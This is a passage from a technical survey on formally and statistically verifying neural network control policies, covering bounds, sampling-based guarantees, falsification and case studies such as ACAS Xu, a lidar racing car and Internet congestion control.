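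To find the range, the tool computes the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action within the region. The policy turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. If the score for "left" lies between 1 and 2 and the score for "right" between 0 and 0.5, the probability of "left" is highest (0.88) with scores of 2 and 0, and lowest (0.62) with scores of 1 and 0.5. For the upper bound, the formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus the other action's lowest score instead of the lowest score itself. This is probably a misprint, because it would not always give a valid bound. If the range is too wide, the tool splits the region.

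They also tried shapes other than boxes and a shortcut that merges a region with an earlier one containing it. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Steps | Shape | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | No | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | Yes | 0 | 33 min |
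| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | Yes | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | No | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | Boxes | Yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

The three rows for the bouncing ball describe the same task and starting region. The analysis with octagons proves that the true failure probability is 0, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the approximation. The pendulum's 5.7% may be too high for the same reason. Bacci and Parker could not check this with finer regions or other shapes because those runs exceeded the three-hour limit.

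The cruise control result shows how a short horizon can hide a failure. According to the listed settings, the car may start 3 m behind another car and 4 m/s faster, and it can brake at only 1 m/s². It would need a gap of 8 m to slow to the other car's speed without hitting it, so it crashes after about 0.84 seconds under any policy. The bound of 0.031 can hold for all starting states only if the seven steps end before then.

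### Policies with memory

A policy that sees only the cart's position and the pole's angle cannot tell from one observation how fast the pole is falling. It has to compare observations over time. A recurrent neural network does this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

(a(t), h(t+1)) = r(o(t), h(t))

Here o is the observation, h is the hidden state and r is the network. The action now depends on h as well, so the verifier has to track pairs of environment state and hidden state. It also has to determine which hidden states can occur. Allowing every value of h would make it report violations that depend on hidden states the policy never reaches, and checking only the initial h could make it miss real violations.

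The product construction still works if the memory can take only a few values. For example, remembering one yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. A hidden state with 32 continuous numbers is far too large to divide into cells, since ten intervals per number would give 10³² cells.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) instead describe the loop with linear constraints and unroll it. They allow several agents and an environment that can respond in more than one way, for example because of wind. A "verified" verdict covers every possible response, but the method does not compute probabilities. They prove that verification is decidable for formulas with a bounded number of steps and undecidable in general.

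Their small example shows how memory can make crude bounds worse. A recurrent network receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at each step and computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1))

starting from z = 0. Bounding each unit separately puts y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. The difference y₁ − y₂ could then be as high as 1, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps. In fact y₁ is never larger than y₂, because both depend on the same inputs, and z stays at 0 forever. The separate bounds therefore cannot prove that z is at most 2 after three steps, but an exact calculation can.

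The tool tries fast bounds first. If they fail, it passes the unrolled constraints to an exact optimiser and uses the bounds to fix as many ReLUs as possible in their on or off position.

For formulas without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues search for finite evidence. They can prove an "always" formula by finding an invariant set of pairs, each made up of an environment state and a hidden state. To refute an "eventually" formula, they can use a lasso, which is a trajectory that returns to exactly the same pair without having reached the goal and can therefore repeat the loop forever.

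The paper's pseudocode for the lasso search tests a weaker condition, whether the set of states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step, which can cause false alarms. For example, if x starts between 0 and 1 and grows by 0.5 per step, the sets overlap immediately, but no trajectory ever returns to an earlier state. The actual program probably uses a stricter test, since none of the reported pendulum searches ended before step 13.

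On cart-pole, the formula requires the pole to stay within a given angle and the cart within 1 unit of the centre forever. Hosseini and colleagues tested angles of 4.5°, 6°, 9° and 18°. They proved all four for a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, in 5 to 12 seconds each. A policy with a single layer of 16 failed all four. For a policy with one layer of 32, they proved the 4.5° limit in 41 seconds. The runs for 6° and 18° timed out after 10,000 seconds, but the 4.5° proof already covers these wider limits.

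Unlike the earlier cart-pole proofs by Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, these also bound the cart's position. However, they cover only trajectories that start with the cart at the centre and the pole upright, and they use a version of cart-pole that approximates the trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear ones.

Hosseini and colleagues tested speed on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land in gusty wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the formula limited the craft's angle at a particular step. At step 10, the new method took 396 to 553 seconds and an earlier exact method took 1,392 to 2,241. They describe the gain at larger time steps as around an order of magnitude, but by their own figures the new method was between 1.3 and 4 times as fast wherever it needed the exact optimiser. An older tool was far slower and timed out from step 6.

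The multi-agent test by Hosseini and colleagues has two or four agents that must spread out over a set of landmarks. One formula, ◇≤t□≤t, requires an agent to reach a landmark within t steps and stay at one for another t steps. The other, □≤t◇≤t, requires that, from each of the first t steps, the agent is at a landmark within t steps. They report that ◇≤t□≤t holds and □≤t◇≤t fails. These results contradict each other, because an agent that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second. The paper has probably swapped the two labels. The tests went up to t = 9, and the verification time grew almost exponentially with t.

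## Guarantees from sampled trajectories

Anyone with a simulator can run a policy many times and count the failures, even when the plant is too complicated for any of the methods above. But the result is only an upper limit on how often the policy fails, and there is a small chance that the limit is wrong.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each run begins in a random starting state and meets random disturbances, and let p be the unknown probability that a run violates the specification. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains solves

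(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Showing that the failure probability is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a thousand. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), this kind of test is well established, typically in mechanical and electrical engineering.

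In this formula, the number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, the size of the network or the plant's equations. A quadrotor therefore needs no more runs than cart-pole, although dividing its state space into cells gives a far larger model. A longer horizon makes each run slower but does not increase the number of runs needed.

Under the bound of one failure in a thousand, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could still have ten failures a day. The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls the distribution met in real use the operational profile, and requires each test case to be as likely in testing as in real use.

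Suppose it rains in 1% of the simulated runs. Then 3,000 failure-free runs include about 30 in the rain, and those 30 alone support only the claim that the failure rate in rain is below about 10%. In a city where it rains half the time, the test results would be compatible with an overall failure rate of about 5%. The guarantee is also limited to the simulator's physics and the chosen horizon, so 20-second runs give no information about the 21st second.

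Independence between trajectories matters too. Cutting one long simulation into 3,000 pieces does not give 3,000 independent runs, because each piece starts where the last one ended.

### Training until the policy passes

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds such a test into training. Its method, Curr-ES, draws starting states uniformly from an ellipsoid and adds random disturbances. It trains the network by trying random changes to the weights and moving towards those that score well, then tests the policy on new runs. If any runs fail, it adds them to the training set and resumes training. If none fail, it enlarges the ellipsoid and repeats.

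The test is meant to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%, which requires 459 failure-free runs by the formula above. Curcio and colleagues applied the same test to policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with three variants of it. The table shows the estimated probability of a safety violation.

| Policy | Cart-pole, initial region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
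|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with a Lyapunov-based reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with safety constraints | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting a linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

The SAC policies had all converged to similar returns in training, so these differences were not visible in the returns. The comparison gives an advantage to Curr-ES, which kept training on failures from the test's own distribution until it passed.

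The enlarged regions are 6.14 times the size of the initial region for cart-pole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. If these figures are ratios of volumes, as the problem statement implies, both regions grew by about 57% per state variable on average. The quadrotor's figure is larger mainly because the quadrotor has 12 state variables, while cart-pole has four.

In high dimensions, the test also rarely starts runs near the center of the region it samples. Shrinking a 12-dimensional ellipsoid to half its width leaves only 1/4,096 of its volume, so a test of 459 runs would usually include no start from this central part, although successful runs pass through it on their way to a stable hover.

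Repeated testing weakens the stated confidence. A policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has a 1% chance of passing by luck. If training produced 100 such policies in a row, the chance that at least one passed would be 63%. Dividing the permitted 1% error among the 100 attempts would solve this, but each test would then need 917 runs instead of 459. Curcio and colleagues restart the test after retraining, which keeps the new runs independent, but they do not describe such a correction.

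### Statistical model checking

When a policy sometimes fails, the useful result is an estimate of how often. Statistical model checking runs the loop many times, records the fraction of runs that satisfy a temporal formula and puts a confidence interval around it. A common formula for the number of runs is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact distribution of the number of successes. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

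Many tools use confidence intervals that miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. The width of the textbook interval depends on the variation among the observed results, so after 50 failure-free runs the interval shrinks to a single point at a failure probability of 0. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Of the ten tools that let the user fix the precision in advance, only two used a provably sound method by default.

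Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities. Budde and colleagues tested the textbook confidence interval on a small model in which a rare, large reward determines the average. With 500 runs, the supposed 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most sets of runs missed the rare event. Sampled runs of a policy can miss a rare disaster in the same way and so underestimate its average penalty. Sound intervals exist if the penalty per run has a known maximum. Without one, samples alone can't provide an upper limit on the average.

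Gros and colleagues applied statistical model checking to neural policies and called the result deep statistical model checking. At each step, the simulation passes the current state to the network and carries out the action it returns. The method never examines the network's weights, but *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that it needs an executable formal model of the task.

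Gros and colleagues tested policies with two hidden layers of 64 units on Racetrack, a game in which a car must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. Each action changes the car's velocity by at most one unit in each direction, and with probability 0.2 the action has no effect, to simulate a slippery road. They estimated the crash probability from every cell of the map, with an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest map, but exceeded 0.5 over significant areas of two larger maps. The confidence applies to each cell separately, so on a map with hundreds of cells some estimates may be off by more than 0.01.

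The training curve is a poor substitute for this analysis. In one comparison, a policy's average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, while its chance of reaching the goal fell below 0.25 in an area near the start.

Gros and colleagues also refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, though each run took longer and there were more cells to test. Mediocre policies needed the most runs, because results vary most when a policy succeeds about half the time. The whole scaling study still took 158,377 hours of processing.

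More recent work uses sampling where exact calculation takes a lot of computation. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while a policy is learning. The shield can either calculate an action's risk exactly from a learned model of the environment or estimate it by sampling paths from that model. Sampling may account for half of the permitted error, which leaves the other half for mistakes in the model.

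Marzari and Marchesini (2026) verify policies with memory in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They run the policy to find which hidden states occur, then estimate how often it misbehaves, with a bound on the statistical error. Sampling the hidden states this way avoids coarse enclosures that include states the policy never reaches.

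### Conformal prediction

Statistical model checking gives one failure rate for all runs, whereas conformal prediction can warn about the run in progress. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann et al., 2022) applies the method to signal temporal logic (STL). A monitor observes the first part of a trajectory and forecasts the rest, and conformal prediction quantifies the forecast's uncertainty.

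The taxiing aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centre line for 20 seconds. After 5 seconds, a forecasting model predicts the robustness of the whole run, which here is the smallest margin to the 5 m limit. To calibrate the model, an engineer simulates 999 complete runs and records the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness for each. A large positive difference means the forecast was too optimistic. The engineer sorts the differences and takes the 950th smallest, C.

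If a new run comes from the same distribution, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than C is at least 950/1,000, or 95%. If C is 0.4 m and the forecast for the new run is 1.8 m, the monitor can guarantee a robustness of at least 1.4 m at the 95% level. If the forecast is 0.3 m, the monitor can't rule out a violation, and the aircraft could slow down or hand control back to the pilot.

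The argument requires no assumptions about the policy, the plant or the quality of the forecasting model. A poor model only makes C larger, so the monitor's result is inconclusive more often.

The 95% is an average over all runs. If one run in ten is windy, the monitor could be wrong in 30% of windy runs and 2% of calm ones and still meet the guarantee. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 999 calibration runs, the true rate is usually between about 93.6% and 96.4%. In the zero-failure bound, the 95% is instead the confidence that the failure probability is below a given limit.

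If real conditions differ from those in the calibration runs, the ranking argument no longer applies directly. If the change shifts the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, the guarantee falls from 95% to 92%, and taking the 980th difference instead of the 950th restores the 95% guarantee. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) develop guarantees for such shifts. The calibration runs contain no information about the size of the shift, so the assumed limit needs separate justification.

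### Searching for a violation

Random runs are a slow way to find a rare failure. Falsification instead uses an optimisation algorithm to search for the starting state and disturbances that minimise robustness. Robustness guides the search because it is lower for a near miss than for a run that passes easily, while a pass/fail result is the same for both.

In the taxiing example, a first guess at the wind might give a robustness of 1.8 m. The search then changes the gusts, keeping the changes that push the aircraft further out, and lowers the robustness to 0.9 m and then to −0.3 m, which is a violation.

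The search has to find a whole sequence of disturbances, which an overview from the Stanford AI Lab describes as much more challenging than finding a single one. At ten wind values per second, a 20-second run needs 200 values. Even if each value could take only three strengths, there would be about 10⁹⁵ possible sequences. The search may also get stuck on a weaker disturbance. For example, a steady wind from the left might push the aircraft off course by at most 4.8 m, while gusts timed to its steering corrections would push it off by 6 m. A search that makes only small improvements to the steady wind may never try the gusts.

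A search that finds no violation therefore does not prove that none exists, however many runs it used. The zero-failure formula does not apply to those runs either, because the algorithm chose each one based on earlier results. For the same reason, the share of violations among a search's runs is not an estimate of the failure rate.

Proofs can narrow a falsifier's search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) tests control programs that take one of k branches at every step, which gives kᴴ possible sequences over H steps. The tool groups these sequences and bounds the robustness of each group. It discards groups whose bounds show they are safe and sends the falsifier to the rest, starting with the most suspicious. The paper reports speeding up the search by up to 98.27% on a water tank and a car engine, but it does not test policies trained by reinforcement learning. The tool represents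 the plant with a neural network, so discarding a group is justified only if the stated limit on that network's error is correct.

### Estimating rare failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification from two harder tasks: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of any failure. Both require a model of how likely each disturbance is.

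Importance sampling estimates a small probability by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate for that change. Suppose a run has three steps, a gust hits independently at each step with probability 0.01, and the policy fails only if all three gusts occur. The failure probability is one in a million. Estimating it to within about 10% by ordinary simulation would take around 100 million runs.

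If the simulator raises the probability of a gust from 0.01 to 0.5, one run in eight fails. Each failure is then weighted by (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, the ratio of the failure's real probability to its simulated probability. Multiplying 1/8 by this weight again gives one in a million, but about 700 runs are now enough for the same accuracy.

The saving depends on knowing which disturbances cause failures. Suppose the policy also fails after a sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and nobody raised that probability in the simulator. More than 99% of the time, 700 runs would include no such fault. The estimate would then be 11 times too low, and its small statistical error would make it look reliable.

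Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure and could find the sensor fault. Moss credits its original development to Ritchie Lee of NASA Ames. The method usually trains a second reinforcement learning agent to control the disturbances. This agent receives a reward for causing a failure or coming close to one, and a penalty for unlikely disturbances. The penalty is based on the logarithm of their probability, so the penalties for successive steps add up to the penalty for the whole sequence. The penalty is 13.8 for three gusts and 11.5 for the sensor fault, so the agent does better by causing the fault.

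The probability of the failure the agent finds is a lower limit on the total failure probability. It doesn't provide an upper limit, since the agent may have missed other failures. Engineers can still use the failure to decide which disturbances to make more common in importance sampling.

When each run takes a lot of computation, even a few hundred may be too many. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a fast statistical model to the runs made so far and use it to predict where the system will fail, help choose the next run, and estimate the failure probability. This estimate is weaker evidence than a bound from independent runs because it depends on the model being right in regions where nobody has run the simulator.

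## Case reports from aircraft, vehicles and networks

Researchers have also verified policies for practical tasks such as keeping aircraft apart, driving a small racing car and controlling Internet traffic. In several cases, the conclusion changed when the analysis covered trajectories rather than single decisions, or a physical machine rather than a model.

### Collision avoidance for drones

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once per second it advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right at 1.5° per second (weak) or 3° per second (strong). Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and computed the best advisory for each situation with dynamic programming, which solves the model directly instead of learning by trial and error. The resulting table needed too much memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45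 ReLU networks to approximate it using a thousandth of the memory.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved step-wise properties of an early prototype of these networks. For example, they proved that the network orders a turn if another aircraft, the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes such properties as sanity checks, which do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over time.

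Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions, which they define as the aircraft coming within 500 ft (about 150 m) of each other at the same altitude. Their method, quantized state backreachability, starts from the collision states and works backwards one second at a time.

Under a given advisory, the motion over one second is linear in the positions and velocities, so the program can calculate exactly where the aircraft was a second earlier. It then discards the earlier states in which the network would have given a different advisory. To make this easy, Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before the network receives it, in steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°. The network gives only one advisory per grid cell, so the program can run it once for each cell instead of analysing its weights.

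If the search runs out of earlier states, no collision is possible in the rounded system. If it reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran then run the original networks from that start, without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

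In the search, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. A real system has to cope with at least these favourable conditions, so a collision under them is stronger evidence against the networks than one that requires a slow pilot or an erratic intruder. The search usually found a collision in the original system within a minute.

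In one case the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s while the drone flies at 114 ft/s. According to the listed starting state, if neither aircraft had turned, the intruder would have crossed behind the drone and passed about 4,300 ft to its right. After seven seconds, when the aircraft are still 54,500 ft apart, the network outputs a weak right turn. It keeps the drone turning right for another 54 seconds, through almost 90°, until the aircraft are 254 ft apart. The rule about an intruder straight ahead never applies, because the intruder is behind the drone at first and then to its right.

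In another case, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. However, the listed positions and speeds imply that a steady strong right turn from the moment the intruder came into range would have kept the aircraft about 4,000 ft apart, so the choice of advisories seems to have contributed too. A third collision probably comes from how the network receives angles. An intruder directly behind the drone can have an angle of either −180° or 180°. When the angle jumped from one to the other, 17 seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right.

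Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so more than 90% of batches would contain no collision. In every simulated collision with a changing altitude difference, the drone flew at 343 ft/s or less, while the backward search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

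Bak and Tran proved the system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to fly that version. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks.

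### Slow pilots and turning intruders

Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved closed-loop safety for HorizontalCAS, a similar but simpler system in which the drone always flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. They used a method they had introduced in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019). It divides the states into cells (74.1 million for HorizontalCAS) and uses a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give in each cell. It allows for any of these advisories at any state in the cell, and follows all the resulting motions until they reach no new cells.

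If the drone turns exactly as advised and the intruder flies straight, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart for unlimited time. Bak and Tran also analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at these two speeds and proved the rounded version safe in about a minute. The later collisions they found occurred at other speeds, so the results do not conflict.

The proof for HorizontalCAS failed once the turn rates could deviate even slightly from the assumed values. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks that give advisories more readily, and these were still provably safe when both aircraft could deviate by 0.2° per second. That limit is narrow, because the model used to design the system lets the intruder turn at up to 1° per second. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the network analysis took about 100 times as long and the safety proof failed. Because the method over-approximates,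 a failed proof doesn't show that a collision would occur.

With a pilot delay of three seconds, the analysis could no longer rule out collisions in VerticalCAS, a companion system that advises climbs and descents. Suppose the intruder is just above the aircraft and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The aircraft may then pass above the intruder, and the network reverses its advice to a climb, which the pilot again follows late. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the safety proof by adding a rule that blocks a second reversal. Each reversal is reasonable for the positions at that moment, so a step-wise check would be unlikely to flag it.

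### A racing car in a hallway with reflections

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared verification results with the behaviour of a physical F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car had to drive along a hallway and around a right-angled corner. Its lidar measured the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser rays, and the policy used these distances to choose the steering angle ten times per second.

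The plant model has two parts. Equations of motion, with constants fitted to measurements, give the car's position, speed and heading. An observation model then calculates each lidar reading from the car's position and the known walls. For a wall d metres to the side, the reading for a ray at an angle φ from the perpendicular is d/cos φ. The reading is very sensitive to φ when the ray runs nearly parallel to the wall. Without the model's 5 m cutoff on readings, changing φ from 80° to 82° with the wall 1 m away would change the reading from 5.8 m to 7.2 m.

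The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 decisions, from any starting point within a 20 cm wide strip. Ivanov and colleagues cut this strip into slices between 0.1 and 0.5 cm wide and verified each one separately. Each slice took more than an hour on average. The tool spent only about a tenth of that time on the network and most of the rest on the observation model. A ray near the corner may hit one wall or another, and the tool has to follow both possibilities.

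The tool, Verisig, verified seven of the 12 policies that used 21 lidar rays. For a policy with 41 rays, it left only two of 100 slices undecided. It failed with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 of the car's own lidar.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the physical car ten times with each of the 12 policies in a hallway with the modelled dimensions, and ten more times after covering most of its reflective surfaces. They had trained half the policies with DDPG, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and half with TD3, a more stable successor. The table combines their results by algorithm and verdict.

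| Policies | Runs without a crash, reflections covered | Runs without a crash, original hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trained with DDPG, verified | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 trained with DDPG, verification unfinished | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 trained with TD3, verified | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 trained with TD3, verifier crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One verified policy crashed in all ten runs in the original hallway, while two policies that the tool could not verify each completed eight of ten. The proofs were correct for the model, which left out reflections. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the lidar registers open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. With those rays removed, the DDPG policy that had failed every run in the original hallway was safe in only 24% of simulations, compared with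 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 policies.

With the reflections covered, so that the hallway resembled the model, the verified policies completed 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others 45 of 50 (90%). Ivanov and colleagues say verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour under these conditions, but their figures show only that most runs were safe, not that the verified policies were safer. In the original hallway, a policy's training algorithm was a much better predictor of safety than its verification result.

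A proof would cover this problem if its model allowed any five rays near the corner to fail. No such proof is possible for the four policies tested with missing rays, because each crashed in at least 17% of simulated runs. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a policy that tolerates such faults but failed.

### Internet traffic and video streaming

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool called whiRL. Nobody has equations for how the whole Internet will respond to one computer's traffic, so whiRL specifies limits on what the environment can do instead of predicting what it will do.

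Aurora, one of the policies studied with whiRL, decides how fast a computer should send data. Its input is the last ten measurements of each of three quantities that describe delay and lost data. At every step, the oldest measurements drop out, the others shift by one place, and new ones are added. whiRL requires consecutive inputs to follow this pattern and to reflect the sending rate that the policy chose. The new measurements can otherwise take any value the specification allows.

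Eliyahu and colleagues used bounded model checking to test four requirements over k steps. To check whether a required action eventually happens, they searched for a lasso, a repeating cycle in which the action never happens.

| Conditions | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no delay, no loss | Eventually change the sending rate | No violation found up to k = 10 |
| Almost no delay, no loss | Eventually raise the sending rate | Violated at k = 2 |
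| Heavy loss | Lower the sending rate immediately | Violated at k = 1 |
| Heavy loss | Eventually lower the sending rate | No violation up to k = 8, no answer for 9 and 10 |

The two requirements for heavy loss show that a mistake in a single decision can be less serious when judged over several steps. Aurora sometimes keeps its rate steady when it should reduce it, but whiRL found no cycle of up to eight steps in which it keeps making that mistake. The result in the second row is more worrying because, on an excellent connection, the policy can keep lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and then stay there.

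Because whiRL allows more behaviour than a real network would show, a counterexample may require a sequence of measurements that no real network produces. This is a minor concern for the second row, because a connection can easily stay fast and loss-free for a while.

Pensieve chooses the picture quality for streamed video. For every length k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a short video that Pensieve would stream entirely at the lowest quality even though the connection could support higher quality. It found no case over the same lengths in which Pensieve kept choosing high quality on a very poor connection. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward penalizes interruptions much more than poor picture quality.

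These results apply to modified versions of the policies. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLUs because their verifier did not support its original tanh units, and they made Pensieve always take its most likely action. They also warn that some of the original systems have manual rules that override the network in such situations.

The first version of whiRL could rarely prove a useful property unless the system stopped after a few steps. In whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues added k-induction and a partly automated search for invariants, and they report proving properties of the same three systems that the first version could not. Their model of Aurora, a congestion controller, treats every possible history as a starting state because a congestion controller should recover from any situation. A safety requirement such as "lower the rate immediately" can therefore be checked one step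 at a time, but a requirement that something happen "eventually" still involves several steps.

### Robots that turn in circles

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used a similar limit on inputs for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its policy receives seven lidar distances and the direction and distance of the target, and chooses between moving forward and turning 30° left or right. They trained 780 policies with three algorithms and kept only those that succeeded in at least 96% of training attempts.

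The lidar rays were set 30° apart, the same as the robot's turning angle, so that the verifier would not need a model of the room. After a right turn, six of the seven rays point where a neighbouring ray pointed before, so only one reading is new. If the robot turns right and then left, it receives its original readings again, and a deterministic policy will repeat the two turns forever. The verifier can therefore prove an infinite loop by checking two decisions. Proving that the robot can spin forever takes 12 decisions, because a full circle takes 12 turns of 30°.

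In a single-step check, 752 of the 780 policies could move forward into an obstacle although they had room to turn. The two-step loop also affected most policies, including all 260 that used the DDQN algorithm. Amir and colleagues combined three collision checks with three loop checks, and only two policies passed all six. One of these needed twice as much free space as the other before it would move forward, so the two were not equally useful even though both passed every check.

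Single-step verification queries usually took seconds and two-step queries minutes, but about 29% of the 12-step queries reached the 12-hour time limit. Amir and colleagues also tested the failures they found on a physical robot and report that it showed the same unwanted behaviour.

A training success rate of 96% is compatible with these results, since some of the bad sensor readings may be rare in practice. The loops also depend on the policy being deterministic, because a random choice would sometimes break them. Two of the three algorithms train policies that choose at random, but Amir and colleagues made these deterministic for the analysis.

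The 778 failures in 780 don't show how often trained policies fail in general, because all of these policies have the same network size, reward and task, and they came in groups of five from the same training runs. The other cases don't give a general rate either. Researchers chose ACAS Xu because it was already a popular test case, and a surprising collision is easier to publish than a proof that no collision occurs. Estimating how common such gaps are would require selecting policies without knowing how the analysis would turn out, and checking all of them in the same way.

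### What a guarantee means under each kind of model

These cases model the plant in different ways, so the same verification result means something different in each. The table also includes models learned from data.

| Description of the plant | Example | What "verified" covers | What a counterexample means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | ACAS Xu with a straight-flying intruder | The exact behaviour given by the equations | A real failure if the equations are right |
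| Equations with bounded error | HorizontalCAS with uncertain turn rates | Every behaviour within the bounds | A possible failure, which may need unlucky errors |
| A model learned from data | A second neural network in place of the plant | The learned model only | A real failure or an error in the learned model |
| Limits on inputs only | Aurora in whiRL | Every environment that respects the limits | A failure that may require an unrealistic environment |

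The counterexample column assumes an exact verifier, since over-approximation can add false alarms of its own.

Known equations give the most precise answers, but they do not account for anything the modeller forgot. The racing car's proofs belong in this row because the lidar model treated every reading as exact. Adding error bounds protects against errors of a known type and size. Bounds of a few centimetres on each reading would not have helped the car, because a reflected ray can be wrong by metres.

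Learned models are useful when no equations are available. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) mentions earlier work that joins the policy to a neural network model of the plant and verifies the two as one closed loop. The difficulty is that the learned model differs from the plant. Suppose a learned model of the racing car is wrong by at most 1 cm per step. If the errors add up, the real car could be 70 cm from its predicted position after 70 decisions, more than twice the 30 cm safety margin. The verifier therefore has to add the possible error at every step, which requires a bound on the model's error, and small errors on test data do not establish one.

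Limiting the inputs requires the least knowledge of the plant, but it restricts what one can prove. This approach suits the robot's 30° turns because they shift the readings in a simple way, but when the robot moves forward, all seven distances change by amounts that depend on the shape of the room. Amir and colleagues therefore verified loops in which the robot turns on the spot, and did not verify that it eventually reaches its target.

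## Results from the shared competitions

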